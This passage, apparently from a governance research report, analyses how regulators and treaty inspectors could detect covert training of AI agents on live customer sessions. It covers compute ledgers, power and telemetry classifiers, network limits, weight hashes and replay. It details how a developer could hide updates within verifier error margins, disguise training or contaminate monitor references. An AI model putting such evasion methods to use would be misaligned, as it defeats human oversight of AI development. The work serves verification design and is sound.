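The EU column overstates the time for a real model, because the Commission's total includes pretraining. A model that started with DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the EU threshold after about 20 years of these updates. A year of updates would add only a tenth to its total, well within the 30% margin of error. So a loop of this size would make little difference to the EU's count unless the model was already close to the threshold. Counting further updates matters less for a model above the threshold,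 because its provider already has to assess and reduce the model's risks continuously.

California's threshold is ten times higher, so the updates alone would take almost 300 years to reach it.

### Thresholds written for single training runs

The figure of 108 days depends on adding the compute from all cycles together, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no rule for this. One cycle's updates take 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold. If each cycle counts as a separate training run, the developer could keep training indefinitely without telling anyone. That would defeat the purpose of the post-training limit, which is to prevent large modifications to existing models.

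If the whole loop is one run, the developer has to report it before it starts and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A developer can supply these for a run on a fixed dataset, but most of the data for a live loop comes from sessions that customers haven't had yet. The treaty's technical body would approve a set of small changes to the procedure in advance, but the draft doesn't explain how anyone could approve data before it exists.

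Similarly, a recital of the AI Act says that providers can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because they have to plan a training run and set aside the chips for it. Training on live user sessions has no natural end, so its eventual total compute depends on how long the product lasts and how many people use it. The Commission's requirement to keep a running total handles this better than a separate limit for each run. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes it increasingly unclear what counts as a discrete training run.

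A treaty could also use a running total of all updates to any model descended from the same weights. The total would have to include every branch, such as versions trained for particular organisations. If a developer divided the worked cycle's updates equally among 100 such versions, each would take about 30 years to reach 10^23 FLOP, even though the total amount of training would be the same.

A lifetime total also has a drawback, because the developer in the example would have to stop training that model permanently after 108 days. An annual allowance would let the loop continue more slowly. At 10^23 FLOP a year, the developer could do about 30% of the updates in the worked cycle.

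Any of these limits would still only roughly indicate how much a model can change, because later training can achieve a lot with little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Tülu 405B's training, which taught it to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, equal to about 13 hours of updates in the worked cycle. That stage raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They also cite a much smaller model whose accuracy on school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Both cases used prepared data, and the published gains from Cursor's live training are smaller.

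Erben and colleagues would generally let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute. A year of the worked cycle's updates to a model like DeepSeek-V3 would probably qualify. They would still let the authorities demand a count for any technique that seemed risky, but the authorities would first have to know the developer was using it.

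## What a compute ledger can and cannot show

Counting rules help only with updates that the verifier knows about. A developer could report only customer sessions and still train on some of them. Compute accounting is the main proposal for catching such undeclared training.

Baker and colleagues split the verifier's task into four questions: whether the declared work happened as the developer described it, whether that work complies with the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the developer has undeclared chips. Compute accounting addresses the third question. The verifier estimates how long the declared chips were busy, subtracts the time spent on work it has checked, and asks whether the remaining time is long enough for a violation.

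Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to subtract chip-hours from the total. The verifier can confirm what the chips did, for example by re-running some of the work, or establish that they could not have been part of a large training run because their connections to other chips were too slow or because they were switched off. Scher and Thiergart had large pretraining runs in mind, but they expect that future agreements may also have to cover post-training.

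### Two developers with the same agent

Suppose two companies, SimCo and LiveCo, have identical coding agents and the same number of customers. Both secretly train their agents on the same number of tokens and declare only the compute they use to serve customers. SimCo generates its own rollouts in simulated environments and trains on a fifth of them, while LiveCo trains on its customers' sessions. The table gives invented figures for one day, assuming as before that chips run at 10% utilisation for generation and scoring and at 30% for updates.

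| Chip-hours in one day | SimCo | LiveCo |
|---|---|---|
| Total that the verifier measures | 93,000 | 83,000 |
| Serving customers (declared and checked) | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| **Remainder** | **13,000** | **3,000** |
| of which rollouts | 10,000 | 0 |
| of which scoring | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| of which updates | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the verifier can estimate the chip-hours used for serving to within 5%, its margin of error is 4,000 chip-hours. SimCo's remainder is more than three times that, so SimCo needs to explain it. LiveCo's remainder falls within the margin, so its ledger appears to balance.

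SimCo could declare its rollouts as inference, and an auditor who re-ran them would find that they took place. But the auditor could then ask who ordered 10,000 chip-hours of coding work, and SimCo would have no customer to name, whereas LiveCo has one for every session. LiveCo's entry for serving is true, and its ledger is wrong only in leaving out the scoring and the updates.

The example assumes that both companies learn the same amount from each token. If LiveCo needed 2.5 times as many tokens, as in the earlier comparison of single and grouped attempts, its scoring and updates would take 7,500 chip-hours. That is still far less than SimCo's 13,000, but it is well outside the margin. So whether LiveCo's ledger balances depends on how efficiently it learns from its users and how accurate the verifier's estimates are.

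### How accurate the estimates would have to be

A 5% margin is optimistic. The verifier can work out how many operations the declared sessions required, but has to convert them into chip-hours. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose, the conversion is

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The difficult term is utilisation, which reportedly ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. LiveCo's chips ran at 10% utilisation when serving customers. If the verifier assumes 11%, the same sessions account for only about 72,700 chip-hours, leaving 7,300 hours of honest serving unexplained. If it assumes 9%, they account for 88,900 chip-hours, which is more than LiveCo's chips worked all day, so the ledger no longer reveals the updates.

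Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier assume high chip efficiency, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than expected. This can cause false alarms about honest developers with less efficient software, and they suggest that the verifier could help these developers improve it. Small physical effects also matter. They mention that Meta's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. By the earlier estimate, a developer that trains on 0.5% of the tokens it serves adds only about 0.5% to its chip-hours, which is less than that variation.

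The verifier could compare operations instead of hours. LiveCo's updates run at three times the utilisation of its serving, so scoring and updates make up 8% of its operations but only 3.6% of its chip-hours. Operations are also easier to count for serving than for training, because chips normally perform each inference operation only once but often repeat training operations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run as 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference equals about 15 years of updates in the worked example's five-hour cycle, so a verifier who misjudged the repetition in one large, legal run could miss a live training loop.

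### If the rule bans all training

LiveCo breaks a total ban with its first update. Such a ban removes questions of definition and counting, so detection depends only on whether the verifier can measure finely enough to notice that update. The most obvious thing to measure is electricity, because every operation uses some and a meter on the power supply doesn't depend on the developer's software.

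Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a power meter could miss. They assume that the developer cannot falsify the readings and that the declared work really ran, but that the developer controls everything else. They measured how much energy each operation takes on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and found a range from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the variation comes from the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic takes far less energy than 32-bit arithmetic. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values the chip was multiplying.

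A given amount of energy is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work that the verifier cannot exclude as a fraction β of what the chip could do in the declared format. In simplified notation,

$$\beta = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) + o}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\;\; \gamma\,(1-h)\right]$$

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. Declared work uses between r_low and r_high energy per operation, and hidden work uses at least r_hidden. The term o covers uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for anything other than computing. The speed of hidden work relative to declared work is γ. The left expression is the limit set by energy, which rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have used. The right expression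 is the limit set by time, which falls as declared work takes up more of the chip's capacity.

The two limits are equal at h = 0.42. With the measured values, the energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132)/0.51 ≈ 1.16, and the time limit is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16. In the worst case, hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity could go undetected by the meter. Hidden work can exceed the declared capacity because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Real workloads may never reach this upper bound, but the researchers ran pairs of workloads that drew the same energy, and in one pair the amount of computation differed by 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

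The verifier can lower the bound by finding out more, or by assuming more about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude (upper bound) |
|---|---|
| Declared work used the declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as the language-model computation they tested | 0.071 |
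| Chip was loaded with data throughout, never cold | 0.059 |

Re-running helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the developer's chip ran. Otherwise the bound stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use. The drop to 0.071 relies on measurements of one layer of one open model. If the verifier can instead assume that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 with re-running. The researchers consider 16-bit numbers highly likely for training a frontier model.

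LiveCo's scoring and updates would use about 0.8% of its chips' peak capacity. SimCo's whole remainder would use only 1.8%, because generating rollouts keeps chips busy while doing relatively little arithmetic. Both are well below 5.9%, the most favourable figure in the table. The comparison is rough, since the measurements come from a single type of chip and Kimpson and colleagues offer no version of the formula for a whole data centre. From total energy alone, which is all they used, a verifier would probably miss LiveCo's training and could miss SimCo's too. The pattern of power use over time may be better evidence of what kind of work a chip did.

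A developer can run updates on different hardware from the hardware that served the sessions, so the ledger has to cover all of the developer's chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding undeclared chips is the first part of verification to become unworkable. Under a total ban on training on live sessions, that amount would be very small, because a single small update would be a violation.

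A state that doesn't trust the monitoring could demand a more drastic fallback. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two: full access to whatever the chips are running, or switching them off while inspectors from rival states watch. Switching them off would stop LiveCo's training but would also end the service that the ban was supposed to leave alone.

### If the rule sets a cap

Under a cap, LiveCo can declare its updates and keep training until it reaches the limit. The verifier adds up the declared updates and checks that the compute left unaccounted for is too small to matter. But an amount that is harmless on any one day can become significant over many days.

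LiveCo's updates use about 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP a day on H100s, which would take it past the draft treaty's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in 47 days. If LiveCo used the verifier's entire margin of 4,000 chip-hours for updates, it could perform 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP a day. So after 24 days, the verifier could not be sure that LiveCo was still under the cap, even if the company's ledger appeared to balance every day.

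That calculation treats the verifier's error as the same every day. If the errors were random and independent from day to day, they would partly cancel, and the uncertainty in the total would grow only with the square root of the number of days. The verifier could then rule out a breach for about 18 months. Errors such as noise in a power meter do behave like this, but a wrong assumption about utilisation pushes every day's estimate in the same direction. For a slow training loop, a verifier would therefore gain more from removing constant errors than from taking more frequent readings.

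The cap is also below the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect, which is thousands of chips running for several months. Even 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% utilisation would perform 1.5 × 10^24 operations, 15 times the cap. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, say they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, so even an exact compute total would only be a proxy for the capabilities they want to control.

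### If the rule bans one kind of training

Suppose LiveCo declares every update, and the verifier confirms the amounts and finds no unexplained compute. If the rule forbids only agentic reinforcement learning, the verifier still doesn't know whether LiveCo broke it, because an update uses the same amount of compute whether the model is imitating good code or learning from rewards.

Imitation and reinforcement learning can produce the same weight update. Imitation moves the weights in the direction that makes each recorded action more likely, and REINFORCE multiplies that movement by the reward. If an accepted session earns 1, a rejected one earns 0 and the developer uses no baseline, the rejected sessions have no effect, so the update is the same as if the developer had imitated only the accepted sessions. Anyone writing a rule that allows imitation but bans reinforcement learning would have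 to decide which category this update belongs to.

In Baker and colleagues' framework, the ledger can establish that declared work accounts for the chips' time, but checking whether that work complies with the rules requires examining the models, data and code. They suggest checking that declared training code has the usual structure: a forward pass that measures the model's error, a backward pass, and a simple rule for changing the weights. This guards against fake training code, but it wouldn't distinguish the permitted method from the forbidden one, because reinforcement learning uses the same kinds of optimiser as other training.

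The verifier would need to know where the rewards came from and how the developer used them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI chips, proposes that developers keep a full record of each training run for inspectors to compare with snapshots saved by the chips. Inspectors could use this record to learn, among other things, what share of training steps used reinforcement learning. Scher similarly proposes that inspectors review training methods and data on monitored chips. Both proposals assume that the verifier can find the training, so the ledger is still useful for making developers declare it.

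### The case for keeping a ledger

Compute accounting limits how much undeclared training a developer can do, even when it can't prove that there was none. If LiveCo used the entire 4,000 chip-hour margin for updates every day, it would need about two years to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It also couldn't train on every token it served, because that would double its chip-hours.

The ledger also makes SimCo's route much harder than LiveCo's. Cursor's published record suggests that its agent gained most of its ability from simulation and that live sessions refined the result. If a verifier could reliably rule out large blocks of unexplained inference, a cheating developer would be left with training on live sessions, which seems to be the weaker method. That would help substantially under a rule meant to prevent large jumps in ability, but much less if the developer's agent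 is already strong.

Other records can make the entry for serving more accurate. A customer's invoice often shows how many tokens the customer used, and the verifier can estimate the operations from that number. Free sessions have no invoice, but Baker and colleagues suggest that data owners, especially larger organisations, could keep their own logs and hand them over on request.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a similar check for network traffic. Devices on the cables at the edge of a data centre would record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. The verifier could later pick fingerprints at random and have the developer supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would test whether the declared work produced it. If a share p of the records is false, the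 chance that k random checks find at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports one record in a thousand. If SimCo listed its rollouts as customer sessions, and they made up one record in nine, 28 checks would give the same chance of catching it. LiveCo would pass any number of these checks, because its customers really did send those requests and receive those answers. The traffic records would still help by showing how much serving LiveCo did, which would leave the verifier uncertain mostly about the efficiency of the chips.

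LiveCo must also sign a statement that its chips only served customers. Shavit assumes a developer that will break the rules only if it can still appear to be following them. For such a developer, a false statement on file is a lasting risk. Koopmanschap and Barten write that auditing declared training runs "catches false declarations after the fact". Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could store declared programs securely and re-examine them when better methods exist. Replaying sampled outputs might also expose a change in the weights that the ledger doesn't explain.

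An unexplained remainder can also give the verifier a reason to look more closely. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity. The verifier could ask for clarification, check a larger sample of the company's work, ask for more intrusive access, and in an extreme case demand that the chips stop while it investigates.

It could also talk to the staff. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees the declarations about their own work and asking them privately whether those declarations are accurate. A loop like Cursor's needs people to design the reward, watch for reward hacking and investigate checkpoints that get worse. Any of them would know that "serving only" was false. Baker and colleagues caution that a determined developer might confine the secret to a few loyal people, and a small training loop probably needs fewer people than a large one.

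## Whether measurements on chips and networks can spot the updates

LiveCo's ledger appears to balance because its updates use little compute compared with the verifier's uncertainty about how much serving uses. Updating a model involves different computation from serving it, which changes a chip's power use and the traffic between machines. A verifier with the right sensors might therefore notice an update without accounting for every chip-hour.

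### How an update differs from serving

Serving uses only forward passes, whereas an update also needs a backward pass and an optimiser step. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power recordings from AI chips, shows this sequence during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Each forward pass produces a short burst of high power, and the backward pass that follows is longer and more uneven. After several of these pairs, the chip updates the weights. Power also drops sharply whenever the software saves a checkpoint. During steady serving, power rises while the chip processes a prompt and falls while it generates the answer, but without the large periodic drops seen in fine-tuning.

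Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser step, though brief, does the most to make training recognisable. The chip probably spends most of this step moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power dips.

Large training runs also create a pattern across many chips, which calculate at the same time and then wait at the same time. This happens because each copy of the model works on different data, and then the copies exchange gradients, the calculated changes to the weights, to stay identical. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of how to smooth out the resulting power swings, reports that large clusters can cut their power draw by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. The swings reach the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements by the utility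 Dominion that contained a cycle of about 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a grid stability problem.

Serving a model doesn't involve exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart point out that copies of a model that handle different customers don't need to be closely linked.

### Measurements on a single chip

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data transfers. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They used the recordings to build a classifier, a statistical model that sorts workloads into categories, and tested it on runs it had not been fitted to. Using 30-second windows, it separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching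 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the rest.

The classifier needs to follow the readings over time. In a separate test of 286 workloads that involved no training, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training, so a single reading of that ratio would have misled the verifier about them.

The false alarms are a problem because a developer like LiveCo does far more serving than training. At these rates, the classifier would flag nearly all of LiveCo's 2,000 chip-hours of updates each day, but also about 2,500 of its 81,000 chip-hours of serving and scoring. More than half of the flagged time would contain no update. The verifier could reduce false alarms by looking for many chips flagged at once, as they would be during a large update. That would not help if some ordinary kind of serving resembled training, because the classifier would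 flag many chips at once during that serving too.

Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the developer cannot falsify the readings, although its own software collects them. Preventing falsification would require tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring software, which Kimpson and colleagues say do not exist yet. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the problem by clamping the verifier's own current probe around the chip's power cable. They made 930 five-second recordings on one Nvidia H200, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models whose recordings were not used to fit it. The inference consisted only of forward passes over existing text, so they did not test the classifier on a model generating answers.

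Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a model only to recordings of declared work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle). The monitor raises an alarm when the current looks sufficiently different from that work. Kimpson placed 192 training episodes, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, among a test day's declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

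The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour. It raised none while the chip was generating text. With so little data, the true rate during text generation could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

This approach depends on clean reference recordings. When Kimpson left a kind of declared work out of the reference, the monitor stayed in alarm almost continuously during that work, so the verifier would know something was wrong. Contaminating the reference with training was worse, because the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. About 5% contamination in one part of the reference was enough to hide one kind of training completely. A verifier could also cause a silent failure by accident. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time but those used to define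 normal work did not, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier watch the reference recordings being made and spread them over several days, because a monitor with a reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. The verifier should also run known training occasionally to check that the alarm still works. These tests would have exposed the accidental failure but not the 5% contamination, because the contaminated monitor still flagged ordinary training.

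An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it also went off during a run that calculated updates but discarded them all, leaving the model unchanged.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. This is a bad sign for monitoring coding agents, which probably do a lot of prompt reading as they work through files and test results. A classifier that performs well in one laboratory may need new recordings to be reliable elsewhere.

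### Measurements further from the chip

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two machines with two A100 chips each. Training averaged about 1 GB per second, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kB per second for inference. Their rough calculation for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, gives a similar ratio. Its gradients take up about 1.3 TB for each training step, which might last ten seconds, while a group of 72 chips serving the model would need to send and receive about 1.4 MB of text per second.

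They suggest an alarm or a hard limit at 1 MB per second. Of the permitted workloads they tested, image generation came closest to that limit, peaking at about 700 kB per second. Loading a model onto the machines exceeds the limit, so the verifier would have to allow for it. The prototype also runs on software that the developer controls, so the developer could easily falsify its readings. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that gradients travel only on the internal network, so any sensor has to sit inside the data centre.

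Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the limit may not work against reinforcement learning, which combines a lot of inference with a little training. But an update to a very large model moves a lot of data. If the model in the five-hour example has 1.04 trillion parameters and each gradient takes two bytes, one optimiser step involves about 2 TB of gradients. Even one step per cycle averages about 116 MB per second over the five hours, more than 100 times the suggested limit. The share that crosses any one cable depends on how the developer divides the model among its machines, and a small model might fit on machines so closely linked that the limit does not apply between them.

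A live loop also has to deliver new weights to the serving machines. Cursor's compressed updates are a few gigabytes each, enough to trigger a second alarm that Sarbakysh and Moskvin set at 2 GB in an hour. A developer under a training ban would have little reason to send its servers a slightly different model every five hours, so these deliveries could reveal the loop even if no sensor covered the machines that calculated the updates.

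A power meter for the whole building would be simpler to install, but it is poorly suited to detecting small updates. Kimpson and colleagues searched simulated power readings for the rhythm of a large training run, which they put at about one cycle per second. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of runs in five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The run they were looking for used 90% of the site's peak computing power. Their simulated innocent site had four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, each using a little over 1% of the site's peak, and the method must not flag these. The update in the worked cycle would use about 208 chips, or 1% of a site with 20,000, so the method would probably not flag it either.

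### Detection of disguised training

All five studies also tested training disguised as permitted work.

| Study | Measurement | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in telemetry | 92% on average across 20 kinds of disguise, 43% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | At least 99% for three kinds, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | Supply current | At least 99.9% for each of five kinds |
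| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building power | 87% within a day for the hardest kind |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Traffic between machines | The one kind tested |

The two classifiers' figures are for disguises they had not been trained on. Once Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest result to at least 98% by adding a rule to detect the optimiser step. Kimpson's result is the highest, but it comes from one small model on one chip, and the disguises were not adapted to the detector.

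Time also matters for the building meter. Kimpson and colleagues flagged only 44% of the hardest runs within an hour, about as long as one update in the worked cycle would last.

Disguising a run slows it down. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, training speed fell by 28% to 69%. A slowdown like that would be a strong deterrent for a developer with thousands of chips running for months, but it is much less of one for a small live loop. At the slowest of those speeds, an update that normally takes 52 minutes would take just under three hours, and the next one isn't due for five hours.

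### From test machines to a live loop

The tests were far smaller than a production system. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. Kimpson's model had only 168 million. The update in the worked cycle would need 26 machines with eight chips each. Nobody has tested these chip sensors on a system of that size, though a larger scale may make training easier to detect, since more machines have to exchange gradients. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips.

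The lack of tests under realistic serving conditions is probably a bigger gap. LiveCo's chips handle requests from many customers at once, with prompts of very different lengths, and the verifier needs to know how often this causes false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari list serving multiple users among the workloads they did not test. Kimpson tested a single model with three kinds of declared work, whereas a large developer serves many models and regularly changes the software that runs them. Each change could require new reference recordings.

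Updates in a live loop are short and infrequent, but sensors that run continuously need only seconds to detect one. Occasional inspections are much less reliable. An update that lasts 52 minutes in every five hours is under way 17% of the time. An inspector who knew which machines to check would need 16 checks at random times for a 95% chance of catching an update, while one who picked a random chip among 20,000 each time would need about 1,700.

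The detection rates may also overstate how well sensors would detect training with large batches. Cursor's live training needs large batches, but the company has not published how many optimiser steps each cycle contains. If there were ten, they would come about five minutes apart. Every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp contained a complete optimiser step, and Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained one. Between steps, a sensor would have to rely on the alternation of forward and backward passes, and the published rates do not separately measure how well that works.

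Sensors also have to be on the machines that do the training. In OpenClaw-RL, for example, Wang and colleagues put serving, judging and training on separate chips. A verifier who monitored only the chips that served the programmer's bug fix would detect only serving, however good the sensors were. Once the sensors cover the training chips, the separation makes the updates easier to spot, because no serving is mixed in with them.

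Some systems use the same chips to run the agent and to update it. *Relax* (2026), software for reinforcement learning, lets the developer choose between a shared cluster and separate ones. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) shares the chips so that smaller teams need fewer of them. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took 84–91% of the time in simulated training, so updates may take up only a modest part of the time on shared chips. With live sessions, they could take up even less. Updates account for only 2.4% of LiveCo's chip-hours, so if they were spread over all its chips, each chip would spend about 35 minutes a day on them.

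### Sensors do not record the data

Under a ban on all training, the verifier doesn't need to know what data LiveCo used, because any update breaks the rule. An alarm still doesn't prove a breach, since it could be false or come from other undeclared work. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and the operator gets a chance to explain. In LiveCo's case, an alarm would still be considerably more useful to the verifier than a ledger that appears to balance.

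Sensors could also help with a cap on training compute. If they recorded when each group of chips was training, the verifier could compare those hours with the declared updates. False alarms would limit the accuracy of the total training hours. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would mislabel more hours of LiveCo's serving and scoring as training than LiveCo spent on updates, so the verifier would need to know the false-alarm rate precisely to subtract the mislabeled hours.

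Sensors are of little use if LiveCo is allowed to train tools but not agents. Suppose it declares that its training machines are teaching a code-completion model from public code. The verifier then expects the sensors to detect training on those machines every day. If LiveCo switched to training its agent on customers' sessions, the chips would still run forward passes, backward passes and optimiser steps. Rahman and Tajdari chose readings that reveal nothing about the model's weights or training data, because developers would object to a monitor that exposed their secrets. Network volume wouldn't reveal the switch either, because at two bytes per token, a billion tokens take up about 2 GB whether they come from customer sessions or public code.

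Simulated reinforcement learning might be detectable from the chips' power use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the power used at each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open models. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generated rollouts drew about 600 watts each, while those that calculated updates drew only 130–220 watts because they were waiting for rollouts. Chips that trained the model to imitate examples drew 560–660 watts. In other developers' systems, the chips that calculate updates may spend less time waiting, and none of the sensor studies tried to distinguish reinforcement learning from imitation training. But a verifier who found one group of chips generating text at full power and another waiting for it would have a reason to ask about reinforcement learning.

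Training on live sessions removes much of this clue. The rollouts come from ordinary serving, and a developer that collects a whole batch before starting an update can run its training chips without interruption, as it would when training by imitation. The sessions still have to be scored, but even a judge model that reads them only runs inference, so these sensors would not flag it as training. The verifier would have to use the developer's records to learn where the data and rewards came from, and confirm that those records belong to the update the sensors detected.

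## Records that tie a model's weights to its training data

Cursor's loop works only if customers receive each new checkpoint, because the next batch of sessions has to come from it. A developer who hid every update from the sensors would still have to serve changed weights. A verifier can check whether the weights have changed without measuring any computation.

### Fingerprints of the served weights

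The simplest record is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can recover the weights from the hash or construct a second file that matches it. The developer can therefore send the hash to a regulator without revealing the model. If inspectors later demand the file, they can hash it and compare the two hashes to check that it is the original.

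If LiveCo updated its agent every five hours, it would have to submit 144 hashes in a 30-day month. Under a rule that lets companies serve their existing models but bans training, even one new hash would need an explanation. There might be an innocent one, such as that the developer compressed the weights to save memory, which it could prove by repeating the compression in front of an inspector.

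A hash of a model's weights changes whether a developer adjusts one weight or retrains the whole model, so it can't show how large a change was. It also can't show what data the model learned from. Cankaya therefore considers a broader rule in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states. Developers would commit to every checkpoint, the data that produced it, and the model's scaffold (the prompts, tools and other software around it).

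Cankaya argues that aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the share of compute spent on training, cannot reveal covert development because they contain too little information about which systems a developer built and how it used them. LiveCo's totals, for example, look nearly the same whether or not it trains on its users. Cankaya concludes that a verifier needs evidence that identifies every forward pass, and asks readers whether that is too ambitious. A verifier checking a ban on all training probably needs less. Hashes of the weights and a sample of customers' answers would provide much of the evidence.

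### Recomputing customers' answers

LiveCo could submit the hash of one checkpoint and serve another. To catch this, the verifier can recompute some of the answers that customers received.

Cankaya's design uses the same traffic hashes and random checks as the earlier proposal by Cankaya and colleagues. In the forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the developer can also supply a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request and answer. For each check, LiveCo delivers the stored traffic and the declared weights to a group of computers with no outside connection. Those computers run the request through the weights and compare the result with the answer the customer got. The verifier receives only a finding in an agreed format, such as "match" or "no match".

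If LiveCo used undeclared weights in 1% of its sessions, a random sample of 300 sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The check would still have to distinguish the undeclared weights from the declared ones. Each of Cursor's updates changes the weights only slightly, so the old and new checkpoints will often choose the same words. If they disagreed on one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer would match completely about 61% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer would do so less than 1% of the time. Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of the model's intermediate calculations, which can differ even when the words are the same.

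An honest developer can fail an exact comparison too. Chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling, and rounding then changes the result slightly. To avoid this, the developer has to use software that keeps the order constant, or record enough about the original run to repeat it. If the verifier instead tolerates small differences, it could miss a small update.

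A mismatch can also come from a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya warns that cheaters could pass off real violations as malfunctions, but that treating every bug as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement. Both sides would need to agree in advance on a series of further checks to decide whether a mismatch came from error or malice.

A successful replay shows only that some program turned the request into the answer. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, therefore restricts replay to approved weights and serving code, so that a developer cannot hide training in the program it declares. Plan A would also periodically wipe the memory of the serving machines to stop a hidden training run from building up there. Such wiping is not yet practical. In a first test by the company Amodo Design, wiping one rack of machines took about 24 hours, long enough for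 nearly five of LiveCo's cycles.

Hashes and replay make a secret live loop much harder to run. If LiveCo keeps declaring its January weights after updating the model, the answers it sends customers will stop matching those weights, and if it declares each new checkpoint, the updates are on record. It could train in secret without deploying the result, but its next sessions would come from the old weights, so the loop would no longer be on-policy. LiveCo could also collect sessions for a year, train on them all at once and present the result as a new model. The hash would change only once, and the verifier would have to find out how LiveCo made that model.

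### Re-running the updates

Shavit's 2023 design addresses this with a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run. They choose a few checkpoints at random, load each one, train it on the next k recorded batches and compare the result with the checkpoint that the developer saved at that point:

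$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

W_{i+k} is the saved checkpoint, W′_{i+k} is the one the inspectors produce, and ε is a small allowance for rounding. If LiveCo had trained on customers' sessions and left them out of the transcript, the two checkpoints would normally differ by more than ε.

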